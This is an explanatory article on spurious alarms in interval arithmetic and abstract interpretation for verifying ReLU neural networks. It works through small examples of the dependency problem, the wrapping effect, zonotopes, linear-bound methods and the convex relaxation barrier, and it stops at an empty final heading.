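# Spurious collisions in interval analysis and abstract interpretation of neural networks, and how to confirm or refute them

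## What a flagged collision is and what it proves

A spurious collision is a false alarm in an attempt to prove that a neural network never gives a bad output. The proof method computes a set that contains every output the network can give on some range of inputs, then checks whether that set overlaps the bad outputs. The computed set is usually too large, so it can overlap them even if no input in the range produces a bad output. Most verification papers call such an overlap an alarm, a violation or a counterexample. "Collision" also fits the case where two computed sets overlap each other.

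### The exact image of a region

Once training has fixed its weights, a neural network is a function N that turns n input numbers into m output numbers. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through the layers in one direction. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a non-linear function, the activation, to every sum. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its activation. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) write a network with two such layers as N(x) = σ₂(l₂(σ₁(l₁(x)))), where l₁ and l₂ are the linear steps and σ₁ and σ₂ the activations. The ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

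The *difference network* f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is small enough to check by hand. For x ≥ 0, f(x) = 2x − x = x. For x < 0, both neurons output zero, so f(x) = 0.

A region is a set of inputs, usually a box, which gives each input number its own interval. The *exact image* of a region is the set of outputs the network produces from inputs in that region. For the difference network on the region [0, 1], the exact image is [0, 1].

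Testing inputs one at a time cannot, in general, find the exact image. Even [0, 1] contains infinitely many points, and restricting inputs to whole numbers can still leave too many to test. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey-scale picture can change by up to three brightness levels either way, there are seven choices for each of 784 pixels, which makes more than 10⁶⁶² pictures. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, add that untested inputs may include ones that occur often once the network is in use.

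Exact calculation is possible for ReLU networks, but the computation required grows quickly. Consider the network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. Both neurons are *unstable*, meaning that the sum inside the ReLU can be negative or positive on this square, so there are four sign patterns to check. Where both sums are positive, g equals 2x₁; where only one is, g equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂; where neither is, g is 0. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, so the exact image is [0, 2]. Each further unstable neuron can double the number of patterns. The general problem is NP-complete, as Lemesle and colleagues note, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with network size.

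### Interval arithmetic and abstract interpretation

Interval arithmetic avoids the explosion by replacing every number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Ramon Moore gave the method its modern form in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966), as a way to track rounding errors automatically, although Rosalind Cicely Young had published rules for calculating with ranges in 1931. Three rules are enough for a ReLU network:

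- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- λ[a, b] = [λa, λb] for λ ≥ 0, with the two ends swapped for negative λ
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

On the region [0, 1], the first neuron of the difference network gets the interval [0, 2] and the second gets [0, 1]. The output is [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. This is the *interval image*, the box of outputs that interval arithmetic gives for the network. It contains the exact image [0, 1] but is three times as wide, because the subtraction pairs the largest value of one neuron with the smallest value of the other, even though no single x produces both.

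Abstract interpretation is a general theory of such bounding. Cousot and Cousot (1977) set it out for computer programs in *Abstract interpretation*. The program is run on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. A very coarse description might keep only the sign of each number, which is enough to determine the sign of any product but not the sign of a sum of one positive and one negative number. For a neural network, the analyst first picks an *abstract domain*, the family of shapes that may describe a set, such as boxes or polyhedra. Each layer then needs a rule that turns a shape containing all the layer's possible inputs into a shape containing all its possible outputs. Applying the rules layer by layer yields an *over-approximation*, a computed set that contains the exact image and possibly more. An analysis is *sound* if its computed set always contains every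 possible output. Interval analysis is the special case in which every shape is a box.

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied these ideas to neural networks. Their network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. It had three hidden neurons with a smooth S-shaped activation, whereas later work mostly uses ReLU. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified this kind of machine-learning technique before. They expected some of the violations to be artefacts of the intervals, so their tool, NeVer, checked each one against the real network.

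Later tools encoded ReLU networks as constraints for exact solvers, which worked on small networks but required much more computation on larger ones. In 2018 Timon Gehr and colleagues published AI2, an analyser that applied abstract interpretation to convolutional networks, then the standard design for classifying images. AI2 gave up exactness to handle larger networks, which made false alarms routine.

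### Two kinds of collision

In one kind of collision, a computed set intersects a *forbidden set*, the outputs that a region must not produce. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives an everyday example. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35. A shopper with €15 who rounds each price up to a whole euro gets €16 and would put something back, although the true total is €14.20. Rounding up to the next half-euro gives €15, which is within the shopper's budget.

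Urban's main example is a small network that helps decide whether an aircraft can stop on the runway or should go around. The first output should stay above the second whenever all six inputs are between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first output minus the second within [−6171.35, 5000]. This interval includes values in the forbidden set, which is zero and below, so the analysis raises an alarm.

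In the other kind of collision, which involves no forbidden set, the computed sets of two regions overlap, so an input from one region might give the same output as an input from the other. The sets can overlap even when no such pair of inputs exists. Suppose a clinic has one treatment room, which one patient uses from 9:00 to 9:40 and another from 9:45 to 10:15. If the receptionist blocks out 9:00 to 10:00 and 9:30 to 10:30 to be safe, the blocks overlap even though the patients are never in the room together. The same question arises when a photo service recognises pictures by a short computed fingerprint and needs to know whether edited copies of two different pictures could have the same one.

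The difference network also shows this. Its interval image is [−1, 2] on [0, 1] and [4, 6] − [2, 3] = [1, 4] on [2, 3]. These interval images overlap on [1, 2], although the exact images, [0, 1] and [2, 3], are disjoint. Singh and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between specifications that each run of a network must satisfy and relational specifications, which compare several runs.

### What follows from disjoint sets, and what an overlap leaves open

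The argument for safety uses three sets: the exact image E of a region, the computed set C and the forbidden set F.

1. The analysis is sound, so every point of E lies in C.
2. The computation shows that C and F have no point in common.
3. Suppose some input in the region gave an output in F. That output would lie in E, hence in C by step 1, hence in both C and F, which step 2 excludes.
4. So no input in the region gives a forbidden output.

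The same reasoning applies to two regions. If each computed set contains its region's exact image and the computed sets are disjoint, the exact images are also disjoint, because any shared output would lie in both computed sets.

If C and F overlap, the network may still never give a forbidden output. Step 1 places E inside C, but C may also contain points outside E, and the overlap may consist entirely of such points. For example, the difference network and the function h(x) = 3x − 1, both on [0, 1], have the same interval image, [−1, 2]. Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. Then h gives a forbidden output, since h(0.9) = 1.7, but the difference network's output never exceeds 1. Since C and F are the same in both cases, their overlap alone can't show whether a forbidden output is reachable.

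Some stronger results do prove that the region contains a bad input. If all of C lies inside F, every input in the region is bad. An overlap with F is also proof if the overlapping set is an *inner approximation*, a computed set containing only points the network really reaches.

### The three verdicts

A *flagged collision* is an overlap between a computed set and a forbidden set, or between two computed sets. It is *real* if concrete inputs produce it and *spurious* if none do. The input that produces a real collision, or the pair of inputs when two regions are involved, is its *witness*. The *preimage* of a forbidden set is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. A collision with a forbidden set is real exactly when this preimage intersects the input region.

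An analyst can therefore reach one of three verdicts: ruled out, real with a witness, or undecided. PyRAT, the tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, reports these as verified, falsified and unknown. For the difference network on the region [0, 1], interval arithmetic alone rules out outputs of 3 or more. The collision with outputs of 0.9 or more is real, with x = 0.95 as a witness. The collision with outputs of 1.5 or more stays undecided until someone uses a more precise argument than plain intervals, such as the fact that f(x) = x. An undecided collision is already either real or spurious, but the analyst does not yet know which.

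Verification papers do not always keep these apart. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, call a failed proof inconclusive and use "spurious" in the strict sense, for a computed region that contains no true counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella test only one point in the region. Their solver returns a box of joint angles whose computed output leaves the allowed range, and NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of that box. If the output at the midpoint also leaves the range, the midpoint is a witness and the search ends. Otherwise, NeVer treats the counterexample as spurious, makes the intervals finer and starts again.

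With an allowed range of ±0.575 m, NeVer proved the network safe in the eleventh round, so the ten earlier flags were spurious in the strict sense. With ±0.55 m, it found a witness in the twelfth round. The network could leave that range all along, but the eleven midpoints tested earlier had not shown it. A midpoint that stays within the allowed range therefore leaves the collision undecided, even if the tool labels it spurious.

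Whether a collision is spurious also depends on which outputs are forbidden. For one flagged set of joint angles, the network's output was 0.484 m. This is within the allowed range of ±0.575 m, so Pulina and Tacchella list the case as spurious. But the arm's safe range and all the training data lay within ±0.35 m. With ±0.35 m as the limit, the same angles are a witness. In a simulator, those angles placed the tip of the arm at 0.17 m.

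*Refinement* means repeating an analysis on smaller pieces of the region, or with more constraints, so that the computed set shrinks. A *complete verifier* always determines whether a collision is real, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Patrick Cousot explains on his web page *Abstract Interpretation* that no such tool can exist for computer programs in general, though sound tools with few or no false alarms exist for particular families of programs. Feed-forward ReLU networks are more tractable. Singh and colleagues classify the robustness problem for these networks, which asks whether small changes to an input can alter the result, as decidable but NP-complete. For these networks, the third verdict results from too little time or precision.

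### Missed collisions and wrong specifications

In a *missed collision*, unlike a spurious one, the network can give a forbidden output but the analysis reports none. Suppose someone estimates the image of [0, 1] under the difference network by running it on 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and taking the range of the results, [0, 0.8]. If outputs of 0.9 and above are forbidden, the analysis reports no collision, even though x = 0.95 produces a forbidden output. Step 1 of the argument fails because the computed set does not contain the exact image. Careless rounding can cause the same error on a smaller scale, which is why PyRAT has a mode that rounds every bound outward. Missed collisions are more serious than spurious ones because they can lead to a dangerous network being certified and put into service, whereas a spurious collision wastes the analyst's time and may lead to a good network being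 rejected.

A sound and precise analysis can also check the wrong property if someone defined the input region or the forbidden set badly. This is fairly easy to avoid when the inputs are physical quantities, because an engineer can read the requirement and dispute it. For example, one standard requirement for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, caps the network's score for "clear of conflict" at 1500 when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself.

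Requirements for images are harder to write, because nobody can define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian. Lemesle and colleagues instead use a local requirement in which the label of a given picture must stay the same when each pixel changes by at most ε. If ε is so large that some of the altered pictures show something else, a change of label on one of those is a real collision with a concrete witness, even though the network is right. If ε is too small, a proof of safety covers almost none of the pictures a camera will take. A finer analysis fixes neither problem, because the mistake is in the requirement.

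## Why interval images are larger than the true ones

Each rule of interval arithmetic gives the smallest possible interval for its operation. The interval image of a whole network can still be far too wide, because a network chains many operations and the rules ignore any connection between an operation's inputs.

### The rules for a whole layer

For a layer with many neurons, it is convenient to describe a box by its centre c, which lists the midpoints of its intervals, and its radius r, which lists their half-widths. The linear step of a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. Mathematicians call such a step affine. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give these rules:

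- Affine step: the new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed.
- ReLU: the new bounds are ReLU(c − r) and ReLU(c + r), and the new centre and radius follow from them.

The radius uses the absolute values of the weights because a weight's sign affects only which end of the input's interval makes the sum larger. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2y − 3z, with y and z each between −1 and 1. The rule gives centre 0 and radius 2 + 3 = 5. The sum reaches 5 at y = 1 and z = −1, and −5 at y = −1 and z = 1, so the interval [−5, 5] is exact.

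The same argument applies to any single neuron whose inputs vary independently. The neuron reaches its upper bound when each input with a positive weight is at its upper end and each input with a negative weight is at its lower end. The ReLU rule is exact because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its extreme outputs occur at the two ends of the input interval.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, call an interval rule tight if it always returns the smallest interval containing the true values. They show that chaining such rules gives a sound result, but not always a tight one. The inputs to a network's first layer vary independently because the region is a box, but the inputs to the second layer usually don't, because the first-layer neurons share inputs.

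### The dependency problem

The difference network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has two neurons that share one input. The table shows the calculation for the regions A = [0, 1] and B = [1.5, 2].

| | A = [0, 1] | B = [1.5, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x) | [0, 2] | [3, 4] |
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [1.5, 2] |
| Interval image | [−1, 2] | [1, 2.5] |
| Exact image | [0, 1] | [1.5, 2] |

The interval images overlap on [1, 2], but the exact images are disjoint, so the collision is spurious. The upper bound of 2 for A comes from evaluating ReLU(2x) at x = 1 and ReLU(x) at x = 0. The lower bound of −1 comes from evaluating ReLU(2x) at x = 0 and ReLU(x) at x = 1.

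Interval analysts call this the dependency problem. The intervals in the table would be just as wide for ReLU(2x) − ReLU(y), where x and y can differ, and [−1, 2] is the correct interval for that formula on A. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simpler example, x − x on [0, 1], for which interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] although the value is always 0.

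For x ≥ 0, the input reaches the output by two routes, one with weight 2 and one with weight −1. These partly cancel, so the output changes by 2 − 1 = 1 for each unit of input. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the weights, so the output radius grows by 2 + 1 = 3 for each unit of input radius. Both interval images in the table are therefore three times as wide as the exact images, with the same centres.

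This also determines which pairs of regions collide. For two regions of non-negative inputs, the exact images are disjoint if the centres are further apart than the sum of the radii. The interval images are disjoint only if the centres are more than three times that sum apart. The centres of A and B are 1.25 apart and their radii add up to 0.75, so the exact images are disjoint, but the interval images overlap because the distance is less than 2.25.

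This kind of error can occur even when a network only adds its neurons, as in the two-input network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, each neuron has the interval [0, 2], so the interval image is [0, 4]. The exact image is [0, 2]. The sum can't reach 4 because the first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

Sharing an input does not enlarge the interval image if the input pushes the output in the same direction along every route. One corner of the input region then gives every neuron the value that the bound requires. Urban's lecture slides *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* (2024) contain a small network that shows both sharing that enlarges the interval and sharing that does not. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its neurons depend only on their sum s, which lies between 0 and 2. The first layer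 computes p = s + 4, with interval [4, 6], and q = 0.5s + 3, with interval [3, 4]. All the ReLUs in the first two layers receive positive numbers and so change nothing.

- In the second layer, one neuron computes 2p + 3q. Its interval is [17, 24], which is exact, because p and q both rise with s.
- The other neuron computes p − q. Its interval is [0, 3], but its true value is 0.5s + 1, which lies in [1, 2].
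- In the third layer, a neuron takes half of the first result, subtracts 1.5 times the second and subtracts 8. Its interval is [−4, 4], but its true value before the ReLU is s − 1, which lies in [−1, 1].

The interval is three times too wide after one subtraction and four times too wide after the next. The third layer takes in the second layer's excess width and adds more, because its two inputs also both depend on s.

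### Equal formulas with different interval images

The interval image depends on the formula as well as the function. The formulas (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal for every x. As Harapanahalli and colleagues show, interval arithmetic on [−1, 1] gives [0, 2]² = [0, 4] for (x + 1)², which is exact, and [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + 1 = [−1, 4] for x² + 2x + 1. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 in x² and −1 in 2x at the same time.

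The interval image of a neural network also depends on how the network computes its function. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function, which equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. On the region [0, 1], the first network has the interval image [0, 1.5] and the second has [0, 1]. If outputs of 1.2 or more are forbidden, interval arithmetic raises a false alarm on the first network and proves the second safe.

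The difference network is also equivalent to a single neuron, ReLU(x), whose interval images are [0, 1] on A and [1.5, 2] on B. These intervals do not overlap, so the spurious collision disappears.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of any continuous formula in which each variable appears only once. Few networks have this form, because each input normally feeds many neurons, and many functions cannot be written this way. Rewriting to remove repeated variables is therefore useful for small pieces of a network, such as two linear steps with no activation between them, which an analyst can multiply out into one.

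### Two causes of excess

The interval image can be larger than the exact image because the exact image is not a box, because the layer-by-layer calculation returns a larger box than necessary, or for both reasons. Mao and colleagues separate the two causes by comparing the interval image with the tightest box, the smallest box that contains the exact image.

Even the tightest box around a layer's true image can contain points the layer never outputs. Suppose a layer copies one input t to two outputs. On the region [0, 1], the exact image is the segment of points (t, t), and the tightest box around it is the unit square. Suppose also that an output is forbidden when its second number exceeds its first by 0.5 or more. The square contains forbidden points such as (0, 1), so the analysis flags a collision, which is spurious because the layer's two outputs are always equal. More careful interval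 arithmetic can't remove it, because no smaller box contains the segment.

When a continuous network has a single output, the exact image of a box is an interval, so the tightest box around the image is the image itself. All the excess in the difference network therefore comes from the layer-by-layer calculation, starting with a badly fitting box in the hidden layer. The pairs (2x, x) for x in [0, 1] form a segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1), but the tightest box around this segment also has corners at (2, 0) and (0, 1). The final subtraction turns these corners into 2 and −1, the two false bounds.

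Mao and colleagues illustrate the same process with a small classifier whose two inputs each range from −1 to 1. To prove that class 1 always wins, one must show that the score of class 2 minus the score of class 1 stays below zero. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6, so the proof fails, although the tightest box around the outputs would have been enough.

The remedies depend on the cause:

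- *Bounding the right quantity* helps with shape. In the copying example, the requirement concerns only the second output minus the first. If the analyst folds this subtraction into the layer's weights, the difference becomes 0 · t, and its interval is exactly [0, 0].
- *Rewriting the formula*, or solving an optimisation problem for the true maximum and minimum of each output, helps with the layer-by-layer excess. The result is at best the tightest box, so neither method helps if that box already contains forbidden points.
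- *Shapes with slanted sides*, such as zonotopes and pairs of linear bounds, can help with both, since they can follow a segment like (t, t) at the output and in the hidden layers.
- *Splitting the region* into smaller pieces can also help with both. If t runs over [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] separately, the two boxes no longer contain (0, 1).

For classification, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the aim of interval analysis as finding lower bounds on the correct class's score minus each of the other scores. Mao and colleagues prove that exact bounds on these differences are enough to determine whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region, because this holds exactly when every difference is always positive. For such requirements, a box is a good enough output shape, and the difficulty is computing a tight one.

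### Growth with depth

The excess from computing intervals layer by layer can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, suppose every layer of a network maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) and adds biases large enough to keep all values positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Both inputs have radius 1. Every entry of |W| is 1, so each new interval radius is the sum of the two old ones, and the radius doubles in every layer.

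In the real network, two successive layers turn (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, 2x₁), apart from the biases, so the true radius only doubles every two layers.

| Number of layers | Radius of the tightest box | Interval radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 16 |

Each layer rotates the square by 45 degrees and enlarges it. After the first layer, the exact image is a square standing on one corner, which fills only half the area of the box around it. The second layer rotates the whole box, including the unreachable half, and interval arithmetic puts a new box around the result. Interval analysts call this the *wrapping effect*. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same 45-degree rotation as its example. For a linear step T repeated n times, the paper gives the ratio of the computed radius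 to the true one as ‖T‖ⁿ/‖Tⁿ‖, where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can increase the radius of a box.

For a network of linear layers in general, Mao and colleagues prove that the two boxes have the same centre and these radii:

- tightest box: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| r
- layer-by-layer box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| r

The radius of the tightest box comes from multiplying the weights of all layers and then taking absolute values, so positive and negative routes can cancel. The layer-by-layer radius comes from taking the absolute values before multiplying, which prevents any cancellation. The two radii are equal for every input box if all the routes between each input and each output have the same sign, for example when all weights are non-negative.

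### Growth with width

Adding neurons to each layer creates more paths between each input and output, and so more cancellation that interval arithmetic does not account for. Mao and colleagues measure the loss by *tightness*, the radius of the tightest box divided by the interval radius. A tightness of 1 means the layer-by-layer calculation adds no excess. The difference network has a tightness of 1/3 on A and B.

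Suppose a network has two linear layers with random weights and d neurons between them. Each input then reaches each output through d routes, whose contributions have random signs. The true effect is the sum of these contributions, which typically grows like √d because most of them cancel. The interval radius adds their absolute values, so it grows like d. Tightness, the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, therefore falls like 1/√d. For d = 500, Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about 0.056, which makes the interval box about 18 times too wide. With six such layers, their bound puts tightness at no more than 0.056³, or about 0.0002. In the two-layer case, adding ReLUs raises tightness by a factor of only about √2 for wide layers, because about half of the neurons output zero and their routes vanish.

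An interval can be wide without being loose, since the exact image may be wide too. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures width rather than looseness. Before training, a layer whose neurons each have n inputs multiplies the average interval width by (n/2) times the average absolute weight. With Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose the starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or 45.25 for the largest layer they consider, which has 32,768 inputs per neuron.

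Shi and colleagues reduce the factor to 1 by starting with smaller weights. Mao and colleagues point out that this doesn't change tightness in a linear network, because smaller weights shrink the exact image in the same proportion as the interval image. Smaller weights also bring the images of different regions closer together, so a spurious collision between two regions remains.

The excess is also large after ordinary training. In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) compared plain intervals with a symbolic method that records how each neuron depends on the inputs. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and input intervals 0.02 wide, the average output width was 1088.51 with plain intervals and 1.20 with the symbolic method. Since the symbolic result also contains every true output, more than 99.8 per cent of the average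 interval width was excess. For a network with three layers of 50 neurons, the corresponding widths were 4.70 and 0.62.

The interval width depends on the trained weights as well as the network's size. A network with six layers of 500 neurons had an average interval width of 35.15, far below that of the network with fewer but larger layers. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 in a small image classifier trained on deliberately altered pictures but without interval bounds. When they trained the same design on its interval bounds, tightness rose to between 0.8 and 0.98, but the network classified fewer pictures correctly.

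## Abstract domains that keep more information, and what they still lose

Interval analysis has the dependency problem because an interval records the range of a neuron's possible values but not how the value depends on the inputs. More precise abstract domains record part of this dependence, usually as linear formulas. The linear steps of a network can be applied to these formulas with little or no loss of precision. Most of the remaining over-approximation comes from unstable neurons, whose ReLU inputs can be positive or negative, because no single linear formula describes the ReLU exactly over such a range.

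### Symbolic intervals

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, built a verifier called ReluVal. It gives each neuron two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. This pair is a symbolic interval, and it follows these rules:

- Affine step: the upper formula of a weighted sum uses the upper formulas of the neurons with positive weights and the lower formulas of those with negative weights. The lower formula does the reverse.
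- Stable neuron: if the sum is never negative, ReLU leaves the formulas unchanged. If it is never positive, the output is 0.
- Unstable neuron: ReluVal replaces the formulas with plain numbers, so the output becomes [0, u], where u is the largest value the sum can take.

The example in the ReluVal paper is a small network that steers a drone. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y, with interval [11, 27], and x + y, with interval [5, 11]. The output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second and must stay below 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which collides with the forbidden set. Both neurons are stable, so ReluVal can subtract the formulas instead, which gives x + 2y with range [6, 16] and rules out the collision.

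The same calculation removes the spurious collision between the regions A = [0, 1] and B = [1.5, 2] for the difference network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). Neither neuron receives a negative number on A or B, so the output formula is 2x − x = x, and the computed sets are the exact images, [0, 1] and [1.5, 2].

On the region [−1, 1], however, both neurons are unstable. ReluVal's rule turns them into [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the output becomes [−1, 2], the same as in plain interval arithmetic, while the exact image is [0, 1]. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the overestimation on average even with unstable neurons, but a better rule for these neurons would still be useful.

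### The triangle relaxation of an unstable neuron

Suppose an unstable neuron receives a number z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and outputs a = ReLU(z). The possible pairs (z, a) form a bent line from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this line is the triangle with those three corners. Three linear constraints describe it:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

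The third constraint is that the output lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with these three constraints. It is sound because every true input-output pair satisfies all three.

The excess at a given z is the height of the upper line above the ReLU. For z ≤ 0, the ReLU is 0 and the excess is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z rises. For z ≥ 0, the excess is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z rises. The excess is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this maximum is 1. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, it is only about 0.095, so a neuron that is barely unstable causes little excess.

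### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. Neurons that share a symbol are linked, and addition and subtraction preserve the link. Affine steps are exact because the analysis only has to apply the weights to the constants and coefficients. A neuron's range is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

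For an unstable neuron, the zonotope uses a parallelogram instead of the triangle. Its upper side lies on the triangle's upper line, and its lower side passes through the origin with the same slope, λ = u/(u − l). The rule is a = λz + μ + με, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) is half the vertical distance between these two sides and ε is a new symbol. The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle and includes negative values of a, which a ReLU never outputs.

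One example is the two-input network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]². Its two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and output a₁ and a₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ already range from −1 to 1, so they can serve as the first two symbols.

1. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2 for each neuron.
2. The first neuron becomes a₁ = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½ + ½ε₁.
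3. The second becomes a₂ = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ½ + ½ε₂.
4. Their sum is x₁ + 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂, because the x₂ terms cancel. Its range is [−1, 3].

The exact image is [0, 2], and the interval image is [0, 4]. The zonotope has a tighter upper bound of 3, but its lower bound is looser, below 0. If outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden, both analyses flag a collision, although the network never produces such an output. Both computed sets contain the exact image, so their intersection, [0, 3], does too, but it still overlaps the forbidden set.

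### Linear bounds with separate slopes

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) also bound each unstable neuron by two straight lines, but the lines need not be parallel. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this freedom as the reason CROWN and DeepPoly outperform DeepZ, the corresponding zonotope method. The upper line is again the top of the triangle. The lower bound is a ≥ αz, which is valid for every slope α from 0 to 1. A common rule is to set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

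These methods work backwards from the output. They replace each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, then substitute the affine step that feeds it, and repeat until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Affine steps are exact, since the substitution keeps every cancellation between routes. For the upper bound of the two-input network, it gives:

y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

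With α = 0, the lower bound is 0, so the computed set is [0, 3].

The lines for each neuron depend on its l and u, so the method first has to bound every neuron as if it were an output. A later version, α-CROWN, also searches for the best slopes. The choice of slopes affects the bounds for the difference network on [−1, 1]. For the upper bound, ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1 and ReLU(x) ≥ αx, so f(x) ≤ x + 1 − αx, which is at most 1 when α = 1. For the lower bound, ReLU(2x) ≥ 2αx and ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½, so f(x) ≥ 2αx − ½x − ½, which equals −½ when α = ¼. Setting α = 0 in both bounds would give [−1, 2], the same as plain intervals.

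| Analysis | Difference network on [−1, 1] | Two-input network on [−1, 1]² |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals and symbolic intervals | [−1, 2] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 1.5] | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 3] |
| Exact image | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

For both networks in the table, the linear bounds with the best slopes are as tight as any method can get from the triangles alone. Salman and colleagues prove a general form of this limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. Many verifiers, including some that solve a dual version of the problem, replace each activation with its own convex set. None of them can give a tighter bound than applying the best convex relaxation of each activation, which is the triangle for ReLU, to all neurons at once.

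The bound of 3 in the two-input network comes from requiring a linear upper bound on a₁ + a₂ to hold for every pair (z₁, z₂) in the box [−2, 2]².

1. At (2, 2), the bound must be at least 4, because both neurons output 2 there.
2. At (2, −2) and (−2, 2), it must be at least 2. The centre (0, 0) lies halfway between these points, so the bound is at least 2 there as well.
3. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the centre and (2, 2), so the bound is at least 3 there.
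4. The input (1, 0) produces z₁ = z₂ = 1, and the network's true output for it is 2.

The problem is that the bound must also hold at the corner (2, 2), which no input in the square produces. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term geometric loss for the looseness that results when a bound has to hold on a set of neuron inputs larger than the real one. They distinguish it from functional loss, which occurs when the linear bounds are looser than necessary even for the enlarged set. By their analysis, α-CROWN has no functional loss over its box, so all the excess it adds at a layer comes from the box.

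To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best layer-by-layer relaxation for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The smallest change per pixel at which an attack found a wrong label was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest change the relaxation could prove harmless for the same picture. A weak attack could explain part of that gap but not all of it, because a gap in error rates also remained where an exact solver supplied the true answer.

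*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating each neuron separately. It relaxes a neuron as a function of all its inputs, rather than of their weighted sum alone. In the two-input network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ on the whole square, because x₁ ≤ 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives the exact bound y ≤ 2, which rules out the forbidden outputs. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities beat the strongest possible method restricted by the barrier. A neuron with many inputs has very many of these inequalities, so a verifier must select the useful ones.

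### Multi-neuron relaxations

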